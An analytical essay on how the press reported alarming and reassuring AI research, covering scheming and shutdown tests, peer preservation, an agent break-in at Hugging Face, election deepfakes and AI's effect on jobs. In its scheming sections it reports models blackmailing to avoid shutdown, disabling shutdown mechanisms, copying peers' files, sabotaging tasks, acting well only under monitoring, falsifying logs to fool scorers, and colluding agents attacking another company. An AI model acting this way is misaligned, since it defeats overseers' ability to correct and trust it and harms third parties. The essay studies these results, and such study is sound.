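A shutdown test measures whether a model disobeys an instruction, while a scheming test measures whether it covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by weakening a safeguard while reporting that nothing is wrong. In the spring of 2026, researchers published reassuring and alarming measurements of scheming within weeks of each other, and Fortune described both in one story.

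### Elicited and baseline rates

The elicited rate is how often a model misbehaves in a test built to provoke misbehavior, and the baseline rate is how often it misbehaves without the provocation. Developers can learn from an elicited rate what a model might do in bad circumstances, but not how common those circumstances are. If a model schemes in 80% of conversations that include a certain sentence, and the sentence occurs in one real conversation in 10,000, the sentence would lead to scheming in 8 of every 100,000 conversations, although a headline could accurately report the 80%.

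In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticised early research on scheming for relying on anecdotes and neglecting control conditions. They distinguished a model's ability to scheme from its tendency to do so. They compared the research to 1970s attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language, which collapsed after one researcher reviewed his videos and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. They concluded that the methods then used to study scheming could not support strong claims either that models scheme or that they don't.

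Anthropic's blackmail tests of 2025 are the best-known elicited result. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to email and sensitive data in simulated workplaces. Some models blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors, even when their instructions forbade it. In some scenarios, they used blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Rogelberg (2026) reported in the Fortune story *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use of Claude. The follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

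Models can scheme with little provocation. *AutoHoney*, a conference paper, gave models a goal and then an opportunity to pursue it secretly while they worked on real software. Having a goal mattered more than what the goal was, and even an instruction to promote mechanical pencils produced substantial scheming.

### The March study

Researchers from Google DeepMind and LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme, measured both rates in March 2026. For *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues built four realistic settings in which an AI agent could scheme to preserve itself, gain resources or protect its goals. They then varied the model, its instructions and tools, the stakes, the amount of oversight and how much the agent could influence the outcome.

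Without added provocation, scheming rates were close to zero, except that Gemini 3 Pro Preview schemed in 3% of runs in one setting. The researchers saw high rates when they added passages written to encourage independence and pursuit of a goal. Passages taken from the instructions of real products rarely had that effect.

The provoked behaviour was also fragile. In one case, removing a single tool cut the rate from 59% to 7%. More oversight sometimes increased scheming, by up to 25%, although an agent that weighs its chances of getting caught would be expected to scheme less. This fragility is only partly reassuring, because a small, seemingly harmless change might also raise the rate. Elstner describes the behaviours as possible precursors of scheming, and thinks current agents lack the coherent long-term goals and the ability that would make their deployment dangerous.

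### The Gemini tests of May

Google DeepMind then published two more papers on its own models. In *Gram*, published on 28 May, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) had one AI system simulate a workplace while a Gemini model worked in it as an agent. The 17 scenarios gave the model some incentive to sabotage its work or its safeguards. Gemini models misbehaved in 2% to 3% of runs. When the researchers told the simulating system to push the model towards misbehaviour, the rate rose to as much as 8%. Making the scenarios more realistic and removing the nudges tended to bring the rate close to zero.

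In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. It sabotaged the task in 6.2% of runs, but in only 0.2% after the researchers deleted a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The researchers attribute most of the misbehaviour to two tendencies. Gemini often plays along when it recognises a scenario as fiction, and it sometimes pursues a goal so persistently that it ignores unstated limits.

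The second paper used honeypots, which are realistic opportunities to misbehave that a well-behaved model has no reason to take. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google DeepMind's summary of both papers, the researchers gave three Gemini models real tasks in the company's safety software. One task was to review an upgrade to the system that monitors models like Gemini for signs of scheming. No model schemed without added prompting. When the researchers added encouragement but no hidden goal, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, and only with two of ten wordings.

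A zero is weak evidence if the test could not have detected the behaviour. The researchers checked this by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hidden goals or encouragement, and the measured rate of scheming rose on every honeypot. The RAND and OpenAI biology studies had no equivalent check that they could detect a real effect.

The tests have other weaknesses. Google was testing its own product, and a model might behave better when it suspects a test, though researchers disagree about how often that happens. The Gemini models rarely mentioned being tested during the honeypot tasks. A commenter pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute had found much more awareness in similar tests by asking a model to tell a test from a real session. One of the Google researchers replied that this method would probably show more awareness in Gemini too, but that it overstates what a model notices on its own.

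The reassuring results may not last, either. Gemini 3 models produced noticeably more reasoning about scheming than Gemini 2.5, and overeager pursuit of goals seemed to increase with ability. The same researcher said that behaviour that depends heavily on trigger phrases is itself a form of misalignment, because people will never avoid every such phrase.

Lynch and colleagues got a very different result from Gemini 3.1 Pro that summer. In their simulation, the project's leader had overruled the model's ethical objection to an experiment. Gemini interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered covertly in a combined 200 runs. The researchers found the scenario by deliberately searching for failures and refined it partly against Gemini itself, and they warn readers not to treat the rates as a ranking. In 12 of the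 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test.

This is consistent with the honeypot result, because Google's researchers measured what Gemini does in ordinary coding work, while Lynch and colleagues looked for a situation in which it misbehaves.

### Models that protected other models

At the end of March, a few weeks after the first DeepMind study, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported an alarming result they called "peer preservation", which the DeepMind explanation did not seem to cover. In their tests, a model had to evaluate another model's work or manage the files that stored the other model, and doing the job properly would lead to that model's shutdown. The researchers never asked the model to protect its peer; they only let it learn about the two models' past dealings.

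According to *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, the conference version of the study, all eight models protected their peers in at least some runs. They inflated scores, disabled shutdown mechanisms, behaved well only when they expected monitoring, or copied the other model's files to safety. Models more often protected peers with a record of cooperation, but they sometimes protected uncooperative ones too.

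Fortune reported the most striking rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a friendly peer in 99.7% of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's files in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical. This may be a problem for the user, but it is not scheming because the model does not hide what it is doing.

Dawn Song, who led the study, told Fortune that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of the assigned task. Such language had produced high rates in the DeepMind study. But a scenario can provoke behaviour without it, and this one put a familiar peer's survival at stake in every run. As a rough baseline, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in only 1% of runs without a peer, against an average of 31% with one. The 1% is close to the DeepMind result for the same model.

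| Test | Model | Circumstances | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| March study | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | No added provocation | 3% in one setting, near zero in the others |
| May honeypots | Three Gemini 3 models | No added prompting | 0% |
| Peer preservation | Gemini 3 Pro | Its own shutdown, no peer | 1% |
| Peer preservation | Gemini 3 Pro | Its own shutdown, with a peer | 31% |
| Peer preservation | Gemini 3 Pro | Deletion of a friendly peer | Up to 97% |
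| Anthropic's search for failures | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Managers overrule its objection | 55% (covert cases only) |

The rows measure different acts, so the table does not show one quantity changing. Still, a reporter writing about closely related Gemini models in the same year could accurately have reported a figure as low as 0% or as high as 97%.

The researchers ran the file-copying scenario in two products that companies use to build AI agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied its peer's files. Using these products made the software more realistic, but the threat to the peer was still invented.

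### What the replication changed

A second team later repeated the core experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. Models again protected their peers, and in most scenarios they did so more when the peer had been cooperative. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the published ones.

Gemini 3 Flash, the model behind the 99.7% figure, differed most, by more than 20 points. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers reran their own test on it, unchanged, and also failed to reproduce their published values. The second team suspects that Google had changed the service that gives outsiders access to the model. If so, the study's most quoted number was measured on a model that outsiders can no longer test.

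The second team then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, a scenario that Song had told Fortune her group had not yet studied. The four models they tested protected the human about as much as the AI, with no significant difference. If models protected one another out of loyalty to AI, they should have protected the human less.

A single comparison could still miss a moderate preference for AI peers, because with 50 runs on each side and rates near the middle of the scale, a 95% confidence interval extends about 20 points either way. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how considerately five models treated others, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards their own model family than towards others. This suggests that the identity of the peer can matter, though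 favouring one's own family is not the same as solidarity among all AIs.

The human result also isn't entirely reassuring. An employer that uses AI to assess staff would not want it to falsify reviews to save people's jobs, even if that seemed kind. The second team suggests that models may be too ready to treat others as having moral standing, but still classes the behaviour as misaligned.

The original researchers thought many readers had misunderstood them. "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation," Yujin Potter, one of them, wrote in an X post that Axios quoted in *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026). She said the name described an outcome, not a motive. Song had also told Fortune that her team did not know the cause, and the paper lists role-playing and patterns learned from human writing among the possible causes.

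The complaint is fair for some of the coverage, but the researchers helped cause the misunderstanding. Their abstract calls peer preservation a "goal" that models pursue. Their blog post, which Rogelberg quotes, said models had "spontaneously deceived" people to preserve their peers, and the researchers also speculated about "something resembling AI solidarity". RAND's press release had similarly overstated a reassuring result. In both cases a careful paper came with a less careful public summary, and reporters are more likely to repeat the summary.

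### One paragraph in Fortune

Fortune published its story on 1 April, under a headline about models that "secretly scheme" to protect each other. It reported the DeepMind result in the tenth of about 25 paragraphs, saying that scheming had dropped to almost nothing without goal-emphasising language and that businesses almost never use such language. In the next paragraph, it used this result as a contrast to explain why the new study was different.

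Using an older finding this way is sensible, and Fortune's paragraph was clear. But it went a little further than Elstner's summary by presenting the DeepMind work as the main explanation for earlier results such as the blackmail tests. Elstner makes the narrower claim that passages from real products rarely cause scheming.

Fortune's second story, by Rogelberg on 3 April, left out the DeepMind result, as did Axios on 7 April and two undated stories, Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds* and TechRadar's *Researchers find top AI models will go to 'extraordinary lengths'*. Axios quotes a Wired interview, so Wired covered the study too. The technology section of Supercar Blondie, a popular site about cars and gadgets, ran *New study finds that AI models will lie, cheat and disobey* by Reid (2026). In all, six outlets ran seven stories about the alarming study.

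Axios's coverage was the most sceptical. It included Potter's complaint, one expert's view that models trained on human writing would naturally imitate human protectiveness, and critics' suspicion that the models had recognised that they were in a simulation. It also said that most examples of AI scheming come from laboratories. Gizmodo's subheading was "They stick together", the reading Potter objected to.

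Searches for stories that led with the March study were incomplete, so it is unknown whether any outlet did, and a coverage ratio calculated from those searches would be meaningless. It is still possible to compare how the same reporter treated each finding in stories that mention both. Of the five stories whose full text was available, one mentioned both.

Several ordinary reasons could explain that. The DeepMind result was nearly a month old by then and concerned a model's own survival, while the new study was about models protecting other models. The Berkeley team promoted its work with a blog post and posts on X. Hopman and colleagues summarised theirs on a forum for AI safety researchers, as the DeepMind team had done with its shutdown reanalysis in 2025. Peer preservation was also new, whereas the DeepMind study reported a low rate of a familiar behaviour.

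Reporters were less careful in choosing what to put beside the peer-preservation study. Rogelberg and TechRadar both paired it with a British count of 698 cases in which AI systems had acted against users' wishes or deceived them. Rogelberg reported that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had found the cases among 180,000 transcripts and considered such behaviour widespread. That is about 0.4% of the transcripts, but TechRadar explains that the researchers had collected users' reports from social media, where people are more likely to post strange behaviour than routine success. Although the count is good evidence that such cases happen in real use, it is a poor guide to how often they happen.

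On 6 April, the OECD's incident monitor also logged the alarming study as *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) and classed it as a hazard. A study finding that a hazard is rare is unlikely to get its own entry.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on difficult cybersecurity tasks when a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had designed the test to provoke this. Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

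OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test, and they began looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. They recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

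Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. When the agents explained why, their stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. They were concealing their actions to pursue an aim OpenAI did not intend, which fits a broad definition of scheming but falls far short of plotting against human control.

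News coverage of the investigation again attributed human motives to the agents. In *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), Axios wrote that the agents had "sacrificed their own". METR reported more plainly that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and that agents recruiting others often approached those with little of their budget left. In November, Cassel and colleagues said it was unclear whether the agents had cooperated out of any concern for one another's welfare.

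The break-in does not show that the near-zero results were wrong. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, while the May tests covered only Gemini. The agents had also been assigned to hack, so an attack was much closer to their task than it would be for an agent reviewing code. METR did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how the behaviour arose in training. Its report therefore contains no baseline rate to compare with Google's.

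It does show that a real situation can provoke covert misbehaviour without a prompt designed to do so, as the broken tasks did by accident. Google DeepMind's diagnosis of Gemini, that it pursues goals too eagerly, also seems to fit OpenAI's agents fairly well. In May that diagnosis sounded milder than a hidden agenda, but in July agents trying to get a passing score broke into another company's computers.

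The number of agents matters too. At a failure rate of 0.3%, which 1,000 clean runs can barely rule out, 30,000 agents would produce about 90 failures. The agents also did not act independently. A single agent set up the main message board, and of the 533 agents that had been using it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. Tests that run one agent at a time cannot measure that kind of spread.

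## Elections and jobs: reassuring findings that were widely reported

Reporters largely ignored RAND's final report and Google DeepMind's reanalysis of the shutdown tests, but they covered OpenAI's reassuring biology study widely. Elections and jobs are a broader test of whether reporters avoid reassuring findings. Warnings about AI's effects on both had already reached a mass audience when researchers checked them, and in both cases reporters covered the findings of little effect.

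### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

More than two billion people in at least 50 countries were due to vote in 2024. Many commentators feared deepfakes, AI-made images, recordings or videos that pass for real. The notice for a panel discussion that September, the University of Bristol's *Deepfakes, Disinformation and the Year of Elections* (2024), referred to "much media hysteria" about a "tsunami of deepfake disinformation".

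The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, hosted the panel. In May, according to The Independent, researchers at its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) had themselves warned that deepfakes could create fake political endorsements and confuse voters before the British general election. They urged two regulators to act, although they had so far found limited evidence that AI would directly affect results.

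CETaS then tracked the British, French and European Parliament elections through June and July. It confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British election, as the IET reported, and 11 in the other two combined, according to the trade site Biometric Update. The researchers found no evidence that AI had affected any of the results. In an earlier study they had compared candidates' actual and expected results and found limited evidence that AI had prevented any candidate from winning, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

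Neither method can rule out a small effect. Election forecasts are often wrong by a few percentage points, so comparing the result with the expected one would miss a smaller shift. A count of viral cases leaves out material that circulated privately, and it measures how far deepfakes spread rather than how many people they persuaded. Still, a count of only 16 cases in a national campaign makes a large effect unlikely.

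The centre published its final report in November, a week after the American presidential election. The US campaign had "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of viral AI disinformation than the earlier elections, according to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The researchers again lacked evidence that it had measurably affected the result, but they described networks of bots that imitated American voters and warned that such material was damaging trust in online information.

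### One finding, opposite headlines

The September findings got reassuring headlines. The IET reported no evidence that AI content had affected the European elections, and Biometric Update wrote that the research "discounts deepfake influence". VICE (2024) later cited the 27 European cases in a story about the American election and concluded that AI propaganda had made little difference in either the UK or the US. That went further than the evidence, because the 27 cases came from Europe. Another reassuring headline, in Gizmodo, attributed the small impact to the poor quality of the deepfakes.

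The November report reached much the same conclusion about election results, but most of the headlines the searches found were alarming:

- UKTN's *AI content ‘amplified harmful narratives’ in ‘year of elections’, report claims* (2024), on 13 November
- Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* (2024)
- National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*
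- Digital Watch's *AI threats to democracy spark concern in new report*

Several of these stories, including those in National Technology News and Digital Watch, reported the reassuring finding in their text. Two of the headlines share a phrase about amplifying harmful narratives, which suggests that both outlets followed the same announcement. The researchers had given reporters both the reassurance and a warning. Sam Stockwell, the lead author, said that people "should be reassured" by the lack of evidence that AI had changed a result, "but there can be no complacency". Carter's story, *Researchers Urge for Safeguards Against Future AI Election Threats*, opens with this quotation. The security magazine Intersec (2025) also led with the call for safeguards.

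The change in tone is partly justified, because the American campaign did contain more AI disinformation. But these headlines also suggest that editors tend to lead with the warning when a report contains both a warning and a reassuring finding. A coverage ratio would not show this pattern, because it doesn't measure which finding a story puts first.

The searches found ten outlets that covered the institute's two assessments and only one story about its May warning. This does not mean that reassurance got ten times the coverage, because the searches concentrated on the assessments and the warnings before the elections came from many people and organisations.

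### No mass unemployment, but fewer young workers

Research on jobs was similarly split between a reassuring finding about workers overall and a worrying one about some workers. The two best-known American studies appeared within about five weeks of each other in 2025.

The alarming study came first, in August, when Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford University released an analysis of payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing over 26 million Americans. They sorted occupations by "exposure", a measure of how many of a job's tasks AI could help with or do. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. The paper's November version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), put the figure at 16%.

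The Budget Lab at Yale University published the reassuring study on 1 October, with a co-author from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The researchers compared how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release with how it changed after computers and the internet arrived. The mix was changing slightly faster than in those earlier periods, but the acceleration had begun before ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs was not rising.

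The two studies do not conflict. The researchers' own summary, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, says that their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would detect a house burning down, and that their findings are consistent with losses among early-career workers. Hypothetically, if young people in exposed occupations made up 3% of all workers and a tenth of them lost their jobs, total employment would fall by only 0.3%, which would hardly show up in an economy-wide measure.

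*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study updated in August 2026, now opens with the reassuring finding that there is no evidence of widespread job displacement. It also finds that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment fell about 11% for the exposed group and grew about 10% for the less exposed group. The 19% gap comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, which gives 0.81. Reading the 19% as the share of jobs lost would overstate the fall by more than half.

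The three headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19% are also not directly comparable. The first two came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, and the third is a simple comparison of growth rates. On the simple measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say that they describe a pattern and do not estimate how much of it AI caused. The employment gap for young workers shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that the estimates adjusted for changes at each firm have become more sensitive to how they set up the model.

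Critics have offered other causes. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed higher interest rates, which make firms cut back on hiring. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler blamed remote work. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, they studied 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries, and found that the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappears after accounting for remote work.

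The Stanford team tested both explanations, using some of Lambert and Schindler's own data for the second, and the gap remained. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which neither explanation predicts. This is good evidence that interest rates are not the whole explanation. The disagreement over remote work is harder to settle because AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home, which makes the two effects difficult to separate. A later Brookings analysis called the research on AI and demand for workers inconclusive.

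Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, used Statistics Canada's monthly labour survey to follow three groups of jobs from 2015 to December 2025. In the group that AI seems most able to replace, employment had grown about 10% for men and 5% for women since ChatGPT's release, with no significant difference from the other groups. Employment grew more slowly for people under 30 than for people aged 30 to 49, regardless of how exposed their jobs were to AI. The exception was coding, where the number of workers under 30 stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 grew.

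Only 12% of Canadian businesses reported using AI in the latest period, so few had had the chance to replace anyone with it. About 6% of those using AI said it had led them to cut jobs, which is less than 1% of all businesses. The finding is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when more firms adopt AI. More worryingly, the Bank of Canada has reported that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, although workers there have not been losing or leaving jobs much more often. The Stanford researchers also found that firms were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them.

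### Who covered the jobs studies

The Yale study got prompt and mostly reassuring coverage. Fortune's story, which Allwork.Space republished as *The AI jobs apocalypse is not yet upon us* (2025), appeared by 2 October, the day after the study. Datamation published *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) the same day. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived*, TechRepublic's *Study*, whose full headline was that ChatGPT hadn't upended the job market "…Yet", and Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI* (2025) also led with the reassuring result. Four of the five full headlines contained the word "yet". The researchers had included a similar hedge, "for now", in the title of their Brookings article.

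The Stanford study was also widely covered. The Wall Street Journal interviewed Brynjolfsson. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, wrote that the paper had made him consider changing his mind again, five months after he first took up the question. His headline made a causal claim that the researchers did not make. Fortune covered both studies, and in June 2026 it was still describing the Stanford findings as "stark".

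| Study | Main result | Headlines found |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, August 2025 | 13% relative fall in employment, ages 22 to 25, exposed jobs | Alarming (Thompson) |
| Yale and Brookings, October 2025 | No discernible disruption to the job market | Reassuring (five outlets) |
| Statistics Canada, January 2026 | Similar growth whatever the job's exposure to AI | Neutral (Academica Group) |
| Stanford, August 2026 | No widespread displacement; 19% gap for ages 22 to 25 | Reassuring (Global Payroll Association) |

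These searches were too limited to give a reliable ratio and certainly missed stories about the first Stanford study. But a reader who followed the news in autumn 2025 could hardly have avoided the reassuring finding.

Reassuring coverage also contained errors. The Global Payroll Association's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026), a story about the Stanford update, made a claim about unemployment, which the researchers did not measure. Payroll records don't show how many people are looking for work. The story also reported that American employment had grown by about 6%, but that figure describes the firms in the sample. All of them had stayed in business throughout the period, and their employment grew faster than employment in national statistics.

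Headlines that summer were mixed. Canadian HR Reporter published *How AI is closing the door on entry-level workers* (2026) on 6 August. In late September, Hale (2026) reported for TechRadar that AI was not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. The headline, *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, also included the question "for how long?"

### The tone of AI news as a whole

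Most studies of AI news do not find a general lean towards alarm. Rasmus Nielsen, the Reuters Institute's director, describes British research from 2018 in the article mentioned earlier. Nearly 60% of the articles about AI in that research were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 published studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations" of AI.

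The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a more recent study of AI coverage in the New York Times and leading Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between June 2020 and September 2023. The newspapers often presented AI as unstoppable, although its effects were still uncertain, and all three compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. One of the researchers, João Magalhães, argued that treating AI as inevitable serves the interests of large technology companies.

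Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes about what she calls the "AI panic", thinks the press has favoured stories of doom. In her Freethink essay, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. She also cites a Guardian writer who reported that a piece on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. She adds that Microsoft's technology chief said the New York Times' account of a disturbing conversation with a chatbot was among the most-read stories in the newspaper's history.

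A few wealthy donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have paid for many of the organisations that warn of human extinction. Her second complaint is that reporters who quote these warnings rarely mention the funding. She wants them to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds the work.

Weiss-Blatt and Nielsen partly describe different periods. Most of the research he cites is older, while her evidence comes largely from the first half of 2023, when fear of extinction was at its height in the press. Some of the headlines outside her 13% may have been neutral rather than frightening. The readership figures are anecdotes about famous articles, but they suggest why an editor might expect alarming articles to attract readers.

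Neither side's evidence about tone shows whether editors ignore reassuring studies. A newspaper could run many enthusiastic product stories and still leave out every study that found a risk to be small.

### Passive smoking and reassurance with a sponsor

A reassuring message can also spread widely because somebody with money promotes it. The classic example is passive smoking. Researchers linked it to lung cancer in 1981, and the US Environmental Protection Agency classed it as a known cause of cancer in 1992. *Print media coverage of research on passive smoking* (Kennedy and Bero, 1999) analysed 180 articles from the five American newspapers with the largest circulations and 92 from magazines, published between 1981 and 1994. Of these articles, 62% left the impression that the research was controversial, and this share did not fall as the evidence accumulated.

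Kennedy and Bero found that reporters cited little research paid for by the tobacco industry, contrary to what they had expected. Only 15 of the 121 studies cited had industry sponsorship, though a third of the journal papers did not disclose their funding, so the true number may be higher. In newspapers, 88% of citations were to studies described as finding harm, and only 7% to studies described as finding none. The doubt in the coverage came from tobacco representatives, whom newspapers quoted in 52% of their articles, usually making vague criticisms of the researchers' methods.

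Advertising may also have influenced coverage. Among magazines that accepted tobacco advertisements, 72% of articles presented the research as controversial, against 31% in magazines that refused them. Kennedy and Bero found no such link in newspapers, and magazines that refuse tobacco money may differ in other ways, such as a stronger interest in health. Even so, 94% of newspaper articles gave the impression that passive smoking was a hazard. The industry succeeded in making the danger seem disputed, and it hardly needed reassuring studies to do so.

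AI companies have a comparable interest in reassurance about some dangers. OpenAI and Google published the favourable tests of their own models described earlier, and Google's economists disputed the Stanford results. But the economists' objection about interest rates, unlike most of the tobacco spokespeople's complaints, was specific enough for the Stanford researchers to test and answer.

On jobs, the companies' interests are less clear. A company that sells AI to employers benefits when they believe it can do their staff's work, and the Yale and Brookings researchers list chief executives' predictions of a white-collar "bloodbath" among the alarms they set out to check. Their reassuring result therefore went against some of the industry's sales talk. The main reassuring findings on elections and jobs came from a national research institute, a university, a think tank and a government statistics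 agency, none of which sells AI models. The findings could still be wrong, but reporters had less reason to discount them.

### When reassurance makes the news

The election and jobs findings were easier to report than most safety tests because they answered questions that readers were already asking. Many readers expected the danger, so its absence surprised them. Once an election was over, editors could ask whether deepfakes had been as widespread as predicted. Employment has no such end point, but new figures come out every month and can be compared with the forecasts.

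Statistics Canada's two studies suggest that a plain answer helps a finding get reported. The January study had a neutral title and many findings, and the searches found only specialist coverage of it, including Signal49 Research's commentary *AI on the Horizon*. The agency released the other study in early November, and MoneySense stated the answer in its headline, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The comparison is only suggestive, because the second study also dealt with a narrower and more emotive question, why young people were struggling to find work.

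The reassuring findings also benefited from being about a familiar danger. Editors could keep the word "apocalypse" in the headline of a story reporting that there wasn't one, as Fortune and NewsNation both did. When few readers have heard of a danger, such as a model resisting shutdown, a headline can't attract them in the same way, and the reporter must explain the threat before explaining why it may be smaller than it looked.

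## What the cases share and where they differ

The table pairs each alarming finding from the AI cases with the reassuring finding closest to it in subject. It includes only the outlets that searches found, so a low number may just mean that the searches missed stories.

| Alarming finding | Reassuring finding | Outlets reporting the alarming one | Outlets reporting the reassuring one | Days between | What the reassuring study did |
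|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's interim report (own website) | RAND's final report (own website) | 8, including the Guardian and Gizmodo | 1 (DailyAI) | 101 | Failed to detect uplift |
| RAND's interim report, as above | OpenAI's GPT-4 test (own website) | 8, as above | About 8, including Semafor and Bloomberg | 107 | Failed to detect uplift after a strict correction |
| Virology Capabilities Test (preprint) | Active Site's laboratory trial (preprint) | 4, including TIME | At least 2, including the New York Times | About 300 | Failed to detect uplift, in a different kind of task |
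| Computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues (preprint) | Active Site's trial, as above | 0 | At least 2, as above | 8 (reassuring first) | Failed to detect uplift, in a different kind of task |
| Palisade's first shutdown test (thread on X) | Google DeepMind's rerun (forum post) | 8, including The Independent | 0 | Under 100 | Reinterpreted the behaviour |
| Peer preservation (paper and blog post) | DeepMind and LASR Labs' scheming study (paper and forum post) | 6, including Fortune and Axios | 1 paragraph in Fortune; search incomplete | Under 30 (reassuring first) | Measured a low rate of a related behaviour |
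| Turing Institute's deepfake warning (report) | Its findings after the elections (reports) | 1 (The Independent) | 10, for two reports | About 120 | Failed to detect an effect on results |
| Stanford's payroll study (paper) | Yale and Brookings' jobs study (report) | Many, not counted | 5, including Fortune | About 35 | Failed to detect disruption across the whole workforce |

None of the reassuring findings refuted the alarming finding it was paired with. Most were null results, often from a different group of people or a different kind of task, so both findings could be true.

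Alarming findings got much more coverage than reassuring ones only in the cases of RAND's pair of reports and the shutdown tests. Coverage was about even for OpenAI's test and slightly favoured reassurance in the comparison with Zhang and colleagues. Five outlets covered the reassuring jobs study within days. A general dislike of reassuring findings would not produce this pattern, so it helps to ask where each finding was lost.

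### Where findings drop out

The earliest point at which reassuring and null results can be lost is the choice of question. Researchers who only build tests meant to provoke misbehaviour have no baseline rate to publish, and a company that never compares people with and without its model cannot get a null result. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed what eight AI companies had disclosed about biological risk by June 2025. Ho and Berg knew of nothing that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had released to show whether they had tested for it. Anthropic described ten tests of Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four of o3 and o4-mini. A month later, *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), part of an index by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic.

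The next decision is whether to publish, and the best evidence on that comes from other fields. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, which a journal agrees to publish after reviewing the plan and before anyone knows the result. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

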